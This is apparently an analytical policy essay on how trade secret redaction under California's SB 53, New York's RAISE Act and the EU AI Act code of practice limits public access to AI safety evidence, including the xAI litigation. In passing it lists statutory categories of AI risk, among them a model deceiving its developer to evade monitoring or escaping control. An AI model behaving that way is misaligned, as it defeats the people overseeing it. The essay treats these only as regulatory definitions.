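# How much safety evidence survives trade secret redaction in AI transparency regimes

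## What trade secret exemptions remove, and how to measure what is left

AI transparency laws require developers to publish safety information or file it with a public authority. For example, a developer may have to describe how it tests a model for dangerous abilities or report a serious accident. Drug makers, carmakers and chemical companies have long had similar duties. In all these industries, mandated disclosure means safety information that a law, order or binding policy requires a company to publish or file.

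Nearly all AI transparency rules let companies keep some business secrets, usually by redacting documents, which means removing parts before release. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, allows this. According to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), so do draft bills in four American states. The public therefore reads an incomplete safety document, and the company has usually chosen what to remove.

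### Why the laws let companies keep secrets

One reason for trade secret exemptions is that a company earns less from research it paid for if rivals can read the results in a public filing. The European Medicines Agency (2019), which publishes the trial reports behind EU drug approvals, said in its publication policy that it did not intend to weaken the incentive to fund research. American law goes further and can treat a trade secret as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government could not simply publish data Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy. Data that Monsanto submitted after the promise ended did not get this protection. The outcome depended on what the company could reasonably expect, so Hattingh argues that a generous exemption for AI companies today creates an expectation they could use to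 challenge a stricter law later.

Regulators also want frank reports. A consortium of American nuclear plant operators used to compile safety reports from what ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) describes as candid comments by plant employees, and gave them voluntarily to the nuclear regulator. When an outside group sued to see the reports, a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them. The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) explains the reasoning. Disclosure might stop companies from volunteering information, while information they are compelled to provide might become unreliable. The candour argument is therefore weaker for mandated disclosure, because a developer that must file a safety report cannot stop filing, though it can write less or write more vaguely.

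The third argument concerns free use by competitors, which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has raised in court. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that the law has no trade secret exemption. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company's complaint that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge found xAI's account of its secrets too abstract because the company had never alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. xAI appealed, arguing that even a partial account of its sources could tip off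 rivals. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November.

The free-use argument is strong for a recipe or a manufacturing instruction, which a rival can copy, and weaker for general descriptions. Safety results are harder to classify. A rival gains little from a bare count of failed tests, but Hattingh includes "knowledge of what does not work" among the things an AI company could claim as a secret, and a good safety report contains a lot of that knowledge.

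### The case against

The main objection to trade secret exemptions is that they let a company decide whether to disclose information that could embarrass it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, a legal fellow argues that the firms that build generative AI systems should not also decide what the public gets to know about them.

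The same fact can be both a commercial secret and evidence of a hazard. Morten (2023), in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, describes how the Winthrop Chemical Company's best-selling antibiotic turned out in 1941 to have deadly contamination. Winthrop had put tableting machines for two different drugs side by side in one room. It kept its manufacturing process secret from competitors and falsely told the US drug regulator that the problem was confined to a single lot. The regulator published the details anyway, including where the machines stood, and the controls it then imposed grew into the manufacturing standards that drug makers follow today. Morten accepts that overbroad disclosure does real harm to companies and whole industries, but an exemption for every process detail would have kept the placement of Winthrop's machines secret.

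A company can overclaim without lying, because the legal definition is so broad that it can often find an argument for secrecy. As Hattingh notes, nobody settles the point unless it reaches a court. American chemical regulation gives some idea of what follows. In 2009 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that about 95% of companies' notices on new chemicals contained some information claimed as confidential. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already told GAO that it lacked the resources to challenge large numbers of claims, and GAO's *Chemical Regulation* concluded that the extent to which the claims were warranted was unknown. The 95% figure proves little by itself, since a notice about a new molecule may well contain one real secret, but the trend is more informative. EDF's *Decades of Out-of-Control CBI*, an environmental group's account of a 1992 study for the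 EPA, reports that companies claimed confidentiality more often as they learned that overclaiming had little or no consequence.

Even an honest trade secret claim can prevent readers from judging whether a safety test was any good. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and efficient test that any competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. The law would let the developer remove the whole procedure, and stricter policing of false claims would not help readers because this claim is true.

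### Trade secrets and the wider class

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) applies those two conditions to "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and testing methods can both qualify.

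The term "trade secret" has a narrower meaning under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone request federal records. According to the Department of Justice guide to the act, a trade secret is a plan, formula, process or device that is used in making a product and directly related to its production. One court held that an airbag's features and performance are not trade secrets, because they concern the finished product.

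Confidential commercial information (CCI) is the wider class of business information that a law lets a company or agency withhold. Some American regulators call it confidential business information (CBI). It need not be a formula or method, or have taken any effort to create. The European Medicines Agency defines it as non-public information whose disclosure "may undermine the legitimate economic interest" of the company. Bad test results could easily fit that definition, although the agency adds that clinical data in general are not CCI. The agency and its national counterparts declined to define "undermine" and "economic interest" more closely when commenters on a related European guidance document asked them to. For inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, eCFR's *Definition* even includes the data a company keeps to comply with health and safety regulations.

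Morten describes a still larger set that contains both of these and everything else a company manages to keep quiet, including evidence that it broke safety law. Exemptions for business secrets don't cover information with no real commercial character, but a company can still withhold it if nobody checks.

### Four ways information can be missing

Redaction is only one route by which a safety fact fails to reach the public, and the others are harder to see.

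Strict checking of redactions may lead companies to leave out of their documents some of the information they can no longer black out. Pink Sheet's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that Stephen Bamford, of the drug company Janssen, advised keeping commercial secrets out of published trial reports by never including them in the first place. His advice made sense because the European Medicines Agency had by then rejected most of the redactions that companies proposed.

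A document may also be unavailable to the public because the law does not require it. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes a less stringent report for developers that make less than $500 million. In other cases, the company files the document but the authority keeps it from the public. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, but Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that public records laws do not cover those reports.

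Redaction on publication at least leaves a mark. A reader who sees a black bar knows that something stood there, and roughly how much.

### Other reasons for a black bar

Commercial secrecy is one of several grounds for redaction. Trial reports contain personal data about patients, so publishers remove or alter details until nobody can identify an individual. FOIA has nine exemptions, and Varadarajan's *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* lists national security and personal privacy separately from business secrets. The AI bills that Hattingh studied also allowed redactions for public safety, national security and cybersecurity.

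These grounds protect people other than the company, and their justification is not commercial. Counting a patient's redacted age as a trade secret claim would therefore overstate how much is withheld for commercial reasons. But these grounds can overlap with trade secrecy. A page on how testers got a model to explain how to grow a pathogen might be both commercially valuable and dangerous to publish. Unless the published version gives the reason for each redaction, readers cannot tell trade secret redactions from the others.

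### Three measures

The simplest measure is the share of text removed, in pages, lines or words. Anyone with the published version can usually estimate it, but it gives every line equal weight.

The acceptance rate is the share of confidentiality claims upheld on review. The EPA once left most claims unreviewed, but it now reviews them and publishes the results. Its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* counts cases received from June 2016, and a later version of the table lists 10,693 final decisions. The EPA approved every claim under review in 6,483 cases (61%), denied every claim in 3,042 (28%), and approved some but not others in 1,168 (11%). The rate excludes another 573 cases in which companies withdrew all their claims.

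The rate at which an agency accepts confidentiality claims is informative only if the agency reviews them carefully. In an early set of published EPA decisions, EDF found that the agency had approved 97.8% of claims in whole or in part and had given the same one-sentence reason 608 times. The high approval rate could mean that companies were careful about what they claimed or that the agency didn't look closely, and outsiders can't tell which from a stock sentence.

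The most important measure is whether a reader of the public version could reach the same safety conclusion as a reader of the full one. The public version fails this same-conclusion test if it leads to a different conclusion or leaves the reader unable to reach one. It is fair to hold regulators to this standard, since the European Medicines Agency says one aim of publication is to let outsiders verify the original analysis and conclusions. The test is also the hardest measure to apply because it requires someone who has seen both versions, which happens only when a court opens a file, researchers obtain the complete documents, or a company shows an outsider the withheld material.

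Different measures of redaction can give very different results for the same report. Suppose an AI developer writes a 200-page safety report, and one page gives the number of times testers tried to make the model help with a dangerous task and the number of times the safeguards failed. The developer redacts that page as a trade secret, and an official accepts the claim after review. The share of text removed is 0.5%, and the acceptance rate for trade secret claims is 100%. But without the two redacted numbers, readers can't calculate the failure rate. It could be 20% (12 failures in 60 tests) or 0.1% (12 in 12,000), and the other 199 pages might read the same in either case.

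If the developer disclosed that there were no failures but still withheld the number of tests, readers could not rule out a true failure rate of 10%. When tests are independent, no failures in *n* tests is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*. That is 10% after 30 tests and 0.1% after 3,000.

Conversely, the same developer might black out 60 pages on how it trained the model and leave the test results unredacted. Thirty per cent of the text would be gone, but a reader might judge the risk exactly as before.

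### Three questions for every regime

What a regime lets through depends heavily on who proposes the redactions, who checks them, and what the company must show.

The company nearly always proposes the cuts, but how they are checked varies much more. The European Medicines Agency examines each proposed cut together with the company's justification for it. EPA gives written reasons when it denies a claim, and the company can appeal to a federal court. Hattingh found that the draft AI bills let developers make their own cuts and required them to explain those cuts only as far as they could without revealing the secret. In three of the four states, the attorney general could ask for the full document but did not have to.

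A company might have to show that the information is secret, that publishing it would harm the company, or that the harm outweighs the public's interest in knowing. Industry prefers a light burden. EFPIA, the European drug makers' federation, told the European agency that a company can clearly demonstrate commercial harm only after it has happened, and asked for a precautionary approach. The argument has some merit, because nobody can prove a future loss, but applied strictly it would leave the checker almost no grounds for refusing a claim. Hattingh proposes that a developer could not redact a trade secret if the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk. Under that rule, the invented report would probably have to keep its page of test counts, even if the page was valuable to a competitor.

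## California and New York: developers redact their own safety documents

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers of frontier models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

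The law is about catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

### What the public gets and what only the state gets

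Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

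The framework describes a general approach, so evidence about a particular model has to come from the transparency report, which a developer publishes when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer has to include almost nothing about safety in this report. It must give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the supported languages and output types, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies often publish with a new model.

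Other documents go only to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES). A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

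| Document | Who must produce it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | The public, after the developer's redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries only from large ones | The public, after the developer's redactions |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | OES, and other officials if OES or the attorney general passes it on |
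| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large developers | OES staff with a specific need to know |

SB 53 exempts both kinds of filing from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to FOIA. A journalist therefore can't use that act to request an incident report and have a court review a refusal. The legislature justified the exemption by finding that publishing such filings might endanger the public or hamper the handling of an incident. Its finding did not mention trade secrets. But the exemption covers each report in full, including any part that would be harmless to publish.

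From 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. Few companies train models of this size, so the report may have to be vague. If OES reviewed only two incidents in a year, it could hardly describe either in detail without revealing whose model was involved. The report also omits the internal-use assessments, so the public may learn about that subject only from the framework's account of the company's general approach.

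Some events never reach OES because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign intelligence service stole a company's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would have no duty under this part of the law to tell the state. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

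### Nobody has to check a redaction

SB 53 lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, the developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction, but only as far as the reasons for secrecy permit. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

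These conditions should let a reader see where a developer removed something from a published document and whether it did so for commercial or security reasons. The word "necessary" also sets a legal standard, so a developer can't remove a passage merely because it is embarrassing.

But the act doesn't assign anyone to apply that standard. Developers do not have to file the unredacted version, and no official has an express right under the act to ask for it. On this point the enacted law is weaker than most of the draft bills Hattingh studied, which let the attorney general request the full document. It also differs from the EU's code of practice, under which the regulator receives fuller reports than the public.

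Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a compliant document, and a document with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. But to bring such a case, the attorney general would need a reason to suspect a passage that only the company has read. The five-year copy would then be useful, because a court could presumably order the developer to produce it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers.

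The suspicion might come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe their employer has broken the law and tell the attorney general. Someone who helped write a risk assessment would know whether a blacked-out page contained a trade secret. Outside testers might know too, but they lack this protection because the legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower clause. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), this excludes auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

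The trade secret ground for redaction covers only a developer's own secrets, but the developer may also have signed a non-disclosure agreement with a data supplier or an outside evaluator. Martinez (2025) suggests that a developer could argue that redacting a third party's secrets is necessary to comply with federal or state law, but finds it unclear what justification would be enough. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy term in such a contract could perhaps keep a subject out of a published report altogether.

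Of the three measures, only the share of text removed is easy to apply to SB 53 documents, because developers must mark their redactions. An acceptance rate can't be calculated, since nobody accepts or rejects the redactions. The same-conclusion test is possible only if the company invites an outsider to read the full text, as Anthropic did with a risk report in 2026.

### What moved out of public view during drafting

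SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 also allowed redactions, but it let the attorney general request unredacted copies and required developers to hire an independent auditor. Either the attorney general or the auditor could have checked what the developer removed.

Earlier versions of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million, and made developers publish their risk assessments for models used internally. Amendments listed in the September 2025 committee analysis removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, and replaced the published internal-use assessments with confidential summaries for California's Office of Emergency Services (OES). Other amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and excused misleading statements that a developer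 made reasonably and in good faith.

The change to internal-use assessments was probably the biggest loss for the public. The committee noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, while transparency reports cover only released models. Companies can use a powerful model for months to write code or do research before they sell it. Without these assessments, outsiders have few ways to learn how it behaves. The committee also quoted the expert group behind the bill, which had compared AI companies with tobacco companies that hid what they knew about lung cancer. The group was concerned about access to companies' internal risk assessments, much of which is now confidential.

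Three business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, made a reasonable case for some secrecy. They warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal even the summaries sent to OES. They also cited the same expert group's advice that general details about a model's risks can be public, while developers should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully and after warning those who can fix them. This is a good reason to delay or limit publication of an unfixed flaw, but a much weaker reason to withhold a company's overall risk estimate or the number of tests behind it.

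The associations also objected to having to justify redactions. They would have preferred a law that never required developers to disclose trade secrets, cybersecurity information or other confidential or proprietary information. Readers would have been worse off than with redaction, because developers could have left out the same facts without marking the omission, and "confidential or proprietary" information covers much more than trade secrets.

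### General answers need no redaction

Developers may rarely need the redaction clause, because SB 53 mostly requires descriptions and summaries. According to the committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The business associations still opposed the bill but thanked legislators for changing the level of detail required in the framework.

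Suppose a developer runs 400 tests of whether a new model will help with biological weapons, and the model's safeguards fail in 30 of them. The developer could publish those numbers, or redact them as a trade secret and explain why. It could also write only that it assessed the model for biological risk and that the results fell below its threshold for extra precautions. That sentence might well satisfy the duty to summarise an assessment and its results, and because it redacts nothing, the developer would not have to justify it. A survey that counted only redactions would record the report as fully transparent, even though readers could not calculate the 7.5% failure rate.

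The law limits vagueness by barring frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The sentence would therefore be unlawful if the company knew that its threshold was meaningless. But a true statement can be too general to be informative, and the act doesn't let readers demand the numbers behind it.

xAI's own account of its disclosures illustrates the point. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its suit over the training-data law AB 2013, the company said it had made a "high-level, limited disclosure" that revealed none of its trade secrets. The document it cited was its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework of 30 December 2025. By the company's own description, then, it could publish something under a disclosure law without giving away any secret that it would have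 wanted to redact.

Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of sabotage and loss of control. It also describes the company's tiers for evaluating a model's abilities and how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. These subjects match the statutory list well. At first, readers could not easily download the document or copy text from it.

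Anthropic has also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which it says may go beyond what regulation requires. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework. Breaking a promise made only in a voluntary policy would probably not breach that framework, though the ban on misleading statements could still apply.

Such documents existed before SB 53. Anthropic told the legislature that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said much the same in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), which also reported that companies were unsure how to protect their trade secrets under the new rules. If these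 accounts are right, the law mainly stops companies from abandoning these practices and may not have added much new evidence. Companies also remain hard to compare. The committee had complained that model cards varied so widely in depth that some models could falsely appear safer than others, and SB 53 sets no common format to fix this.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has requirements similar to those of SB 53, according to LawAI, a think tank on AI law. Hattingh notes that it also explicitly exempts trade secrets, so New Yorkers too have to rely on documents from which a developer may remove commercial information.

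The bill that the New York legislature first passed in 2025 was tougher than SB 53 in some respects. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency requirements was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But the bill did not require a transparency report for each released model, which in California is the document most likely to contain test results. New York has since amended the act, so these figures are not current law.

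The two measures also differed in coverage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) found that, as of that October, RAISE applied only to large developers, exempted universities, and covered only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. California's law has no exemption for universities and places some duties on smaller companies.

### xAI's case against forced disclosure

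Both laws avoid a constitutional problem by letting developers keep trade secrets. AB 2013, California's law on training data, lacks that protection, and xAI challenged it on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. AB 2013 requires a summary covering twelve subjects, including the sources and size of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and how the developer cleaned them. The law applies to models released since January 2022.

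xAI's main property argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. The company says that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It gives the example of a developer that trains a legal model on less obvious sources than the courts' own websites. If rivals learned what those sources were, they could go and get the same data. xAI says it protects this information with confidentiality agreements, restricted access and security tests.

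From there, xAI makes two arguments. The more aggressive one is that the law is by nature a taking, because the essence of property in a trade secret is the power to exclude others from it, and publication permanently destroys that power. California offers no way to claim compensation, so in xAI's view the state can't enforce the law against the company at all.

Under the more conventional approach, a court weighs the economic damage to the owner, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected the information to stay secret. xAI says it had no reason to foresee the law when it began developing models in 2023. Hattingh replies that a developer could hardly assume AI would escape such requirements, since AI regulation was then in its infancy and California already required disclosures about products as varied as cookware, pesticides and cleaning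 products. His reply is less convincing for models that xAI had released before the law passed, because a company can't retroactively withdraw from a market.

Hattingh's strongest objection is that the law requires only general information, which he argues would be odd to treat as a trade secret. A developer could say that it filters its data without revealing the rule it uses, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. The objection seems right for most of the twelve subjects, but a list of sources is more specific than a statement about filtering, and xAI's example of unusual legal sources is at least plausible.

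Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026, but he accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood. A company that described its secrets more specifically than xAI did, perhaps in a sealed filing, might do better.

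xAI appealed, and Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its view that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom". California answered that the law serves an important governmental interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In July 2026 a nonprofit and 28 scholars and civil society groups supported the state. Their submission, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), compares the summary to an ingredient label, since developers have to reveal neither their datasets nor their source code.

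The comparison describes AB 2013 well, but it does not settle the property claim. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, finds only one case in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. In that case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts ingredient law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. Of the two judges in the majority, one thought that disclosure wiped out the property completely, while the other relied on the balancing test. A full cigarette formula is much more useful to a competitor than a high-level summary of training data, so the case helps xAI less than it first appears to. It would be a better precedent against a law that required disclosure of exact testing methods.

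### What a win for xAI would mean for safety reports

A victory on property grounds would probably leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act standing. Hattingh notes that both laws exempt trade secrets and argues that the public has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in knowing what a dataset contains. Musser adds that courts have traditionally given states more room when they regulate property to protect public health, which might cover disclosures about safety testing.

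A legislature that later tried to narrow the exemption, for example by making developers publish their test procedures in full, would face the argument that it had to pay for the trade secrets in them. Musser thinks lawmakers can reduce this risk by setting up a way to claim compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a scheme that required pesticide companies to go to arbitration over the value of their data before they could go to court. A similar scheme for AI could let a state publish a valuable test method and pay its owner, although nobody knows what such a method would cost.

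Musser also advises legislators not to promise secrecy for information that they might later want to publish. California has come close to making such a promise by guaranteeing confidential treatment for internal-use summaries. If the state withdrew that guarantee, developers could argue that they had submitted the earlier summaries in reliance on the law, much as Monsanto argued about its pesticide data. A change that applied only to future filings would be easier to defend.

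xAI's free speech claim is more dangerous to safety reporting, because a trade secret exemption offers no protection against it. The company argues that AB 2013 unlawfully compels it to speak and that courts should apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, an article of July 2026, reports that a broad ruling on this point could reach SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. LawAI likewise concludes that xAI's arguments, if courts accepted them, would call the California and New York safety laws into question. A developer could then refuse to publish a risk summary that contained no secrets at all.

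Such a ruling looks unlikely. Judge Bernal applied a less demanding test than xAI wanted, and California and its supporters want an even more lenient one. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for the nonprofit that filed the July brief, expects the state to win, though he is not a neutral observer. He also points out that even if companies ultimately lose, their repeated requests for injunctions could do harm if they kept suspending disclosure laws while models became more capable.

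xAI's own motion contains an argument that would help defend safety reports. It says that consumers care much more about how a model performs than about technical details of its datasets, and it points to xAI's published tests for political bias and for giving wrong answers on request. If performance tests are what the public needs, the results that SB 53 asks developers to summarise are easier to justify than a list of data sources.

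The outcome may depend on whether a court regards a safety report as a statement of fact. The July brief relies on a lenient rule for commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The number of tests a developer ran and the number its model failed would fit that description, but a judgement that the remaining risk of catastrophe is low might not. In November 2026 the appeals court hearing xAI's case ruled on two California climate disclosure laws that raise a similar problem. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk are more like the financial risk reports than the emissions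 figures. The climate ruling does not decide the AI cases, but it suggests that a requirement to publish test counts would be easier to defend than one to publish a company's opinion of its own safety.

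## The European Union: full reports for the regulator, summaries for the public

Under SB 53, California officials read the same redacted framework and transparency report as everyone else. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models instead give their full safety reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and the public gets a summary at most.

The Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to document their models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

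The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act, but they can show their compliance in other ways.

### Who receives what

| Document | AI Office | Firms that build on the model | Public |
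|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | On request | A separate set of information | Nothing required |
| Safety and security framework | Full text | Nothing required | A summary, in some cases |
| Model report | Full text | Nothing required | A summary, in some cases |
| Serious incident report | Full report, subject to other EU law | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| Summary of training content | Public version | Public version | Public version |

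The technical documentation includes the testing process and the results of evaluations, according to the copy of *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* published by RGPD. Every provider must write this documentation, but the AI Office receives it only on request.

The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires model developers to give firms that build products on their models enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. This duty is subject to protections for trade secrets and confidential business information, so a medical software firm might learn that a model makes dosage errors but not how often it made them in tests. Article 53 has no such exception for the documentation for the AI Office, so developers can't cite trade secrecy to keep test results from the regulator.

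Article 53 requires providers to publish only one document, a summary of the content used for training. The Act's recitals say this summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that companies' disclosures were still vague. Even a detailed summary would not show how a model behaved in a safety test, because it would cover only training data, like the disclosures California's AB 2013 requires.

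Public safety summaries therefore depend on the code. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, makes no commitment to publish one.

### What the full reports contain

A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it. The framework covers many of the same topics as the one SB 53 requires, but also includes the company's estimates of when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached.

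The model report is due by the time the company releases the model, and only national security law can justify a redaction. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the company is acting in good faith. Even then, the company must promptly send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

That explanation must be detailed and include the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. The full report must also contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. It describes the limitations of the safeguards and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. It also includes outside evaluators' reports, except where existing confidentiality obligations prevent this.

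For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. Five may be too few to reveal a problem. If a model's safeguards failed in 30 of 400 tests, as in the earlier example, five random samples would have only a 32% chance of including a failure. The AI Office would need 37 samples for a 95% chance. It can ask for more, and the company must also include any test runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

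Incident reports are also more detailed than in California. A company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. Unlike SB 53, the code treats theft of a model's weights as a reportable cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. The code does not provide for a public version of these reports.

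### When a summary is required

Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The code does not define when publication is necessary, so the company makes the first judgement. The company could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risk without the public's help. The counterargument is that independent researchers often find problems that a developer and a regulator have missed, and that these researchers need to know what the developer has already tested.

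A company also does not have to publish a summary of its model report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must be one that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, or one that has been through the full risk assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

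To qualify for the exemption, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, and a new flagship model would rarely qualify. But it also removes the requirement for independent external evaluation, so outsiders might neither test such a model before release nor read a summary of the company's own tests. The AI Office would still receive the company's reasons for claiming the exemption.

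When a company does publish a summary, it can remove material that would undermine its safety or security measures, as well as "sensitive commercial information". The code doesn't define that term, which seems closer to CCI than to the narrower class of trade secrets. It could arguably include a poor test result that would put off customers.

Unlike SB 53, the code also doesn't require companies to mark or explain what they remove. Readers cannot tell whether a missing test result was a commercial secret, a security risk or just a detail that did not fit in a summary. The share of text removed means little because a summary leaves out most of the original. Nobody publishes an acceptance rate either. The AI Office is well placed to apply the same-conclusion test because it can read both versions, but the code does not require it to do so or to report what it finds.

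### Following one failed test

Suppose a signatory finds those 30 safeguard failures in 400 tests of whether its new model will help someone make a biological weapon. If the model still has the problem at release, the failures are plainly relevant to systemic risk and belong in the full report. If the company fixes the safeguards and reruns the tests, it might decide that only the new results are relevant. The AI Office might then not see the original failures unless it asks for the detailed records that companies must keep for at least ten years after release.

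Even if the failures reach the AI Office, the public might not see them. The company might conclude, for example, that no public summary is necessary, or that the model is similarly safe to an older one. A 7.5% failure rate would not automatically rule out the second conclusion, since the older model's safeguards might fail just as often.

If the company does write a summary, it only needs to describe the results at a high level. As in California, the company could say that the risk was acceptable after mitigation and leave out both numbers without redacting anything.

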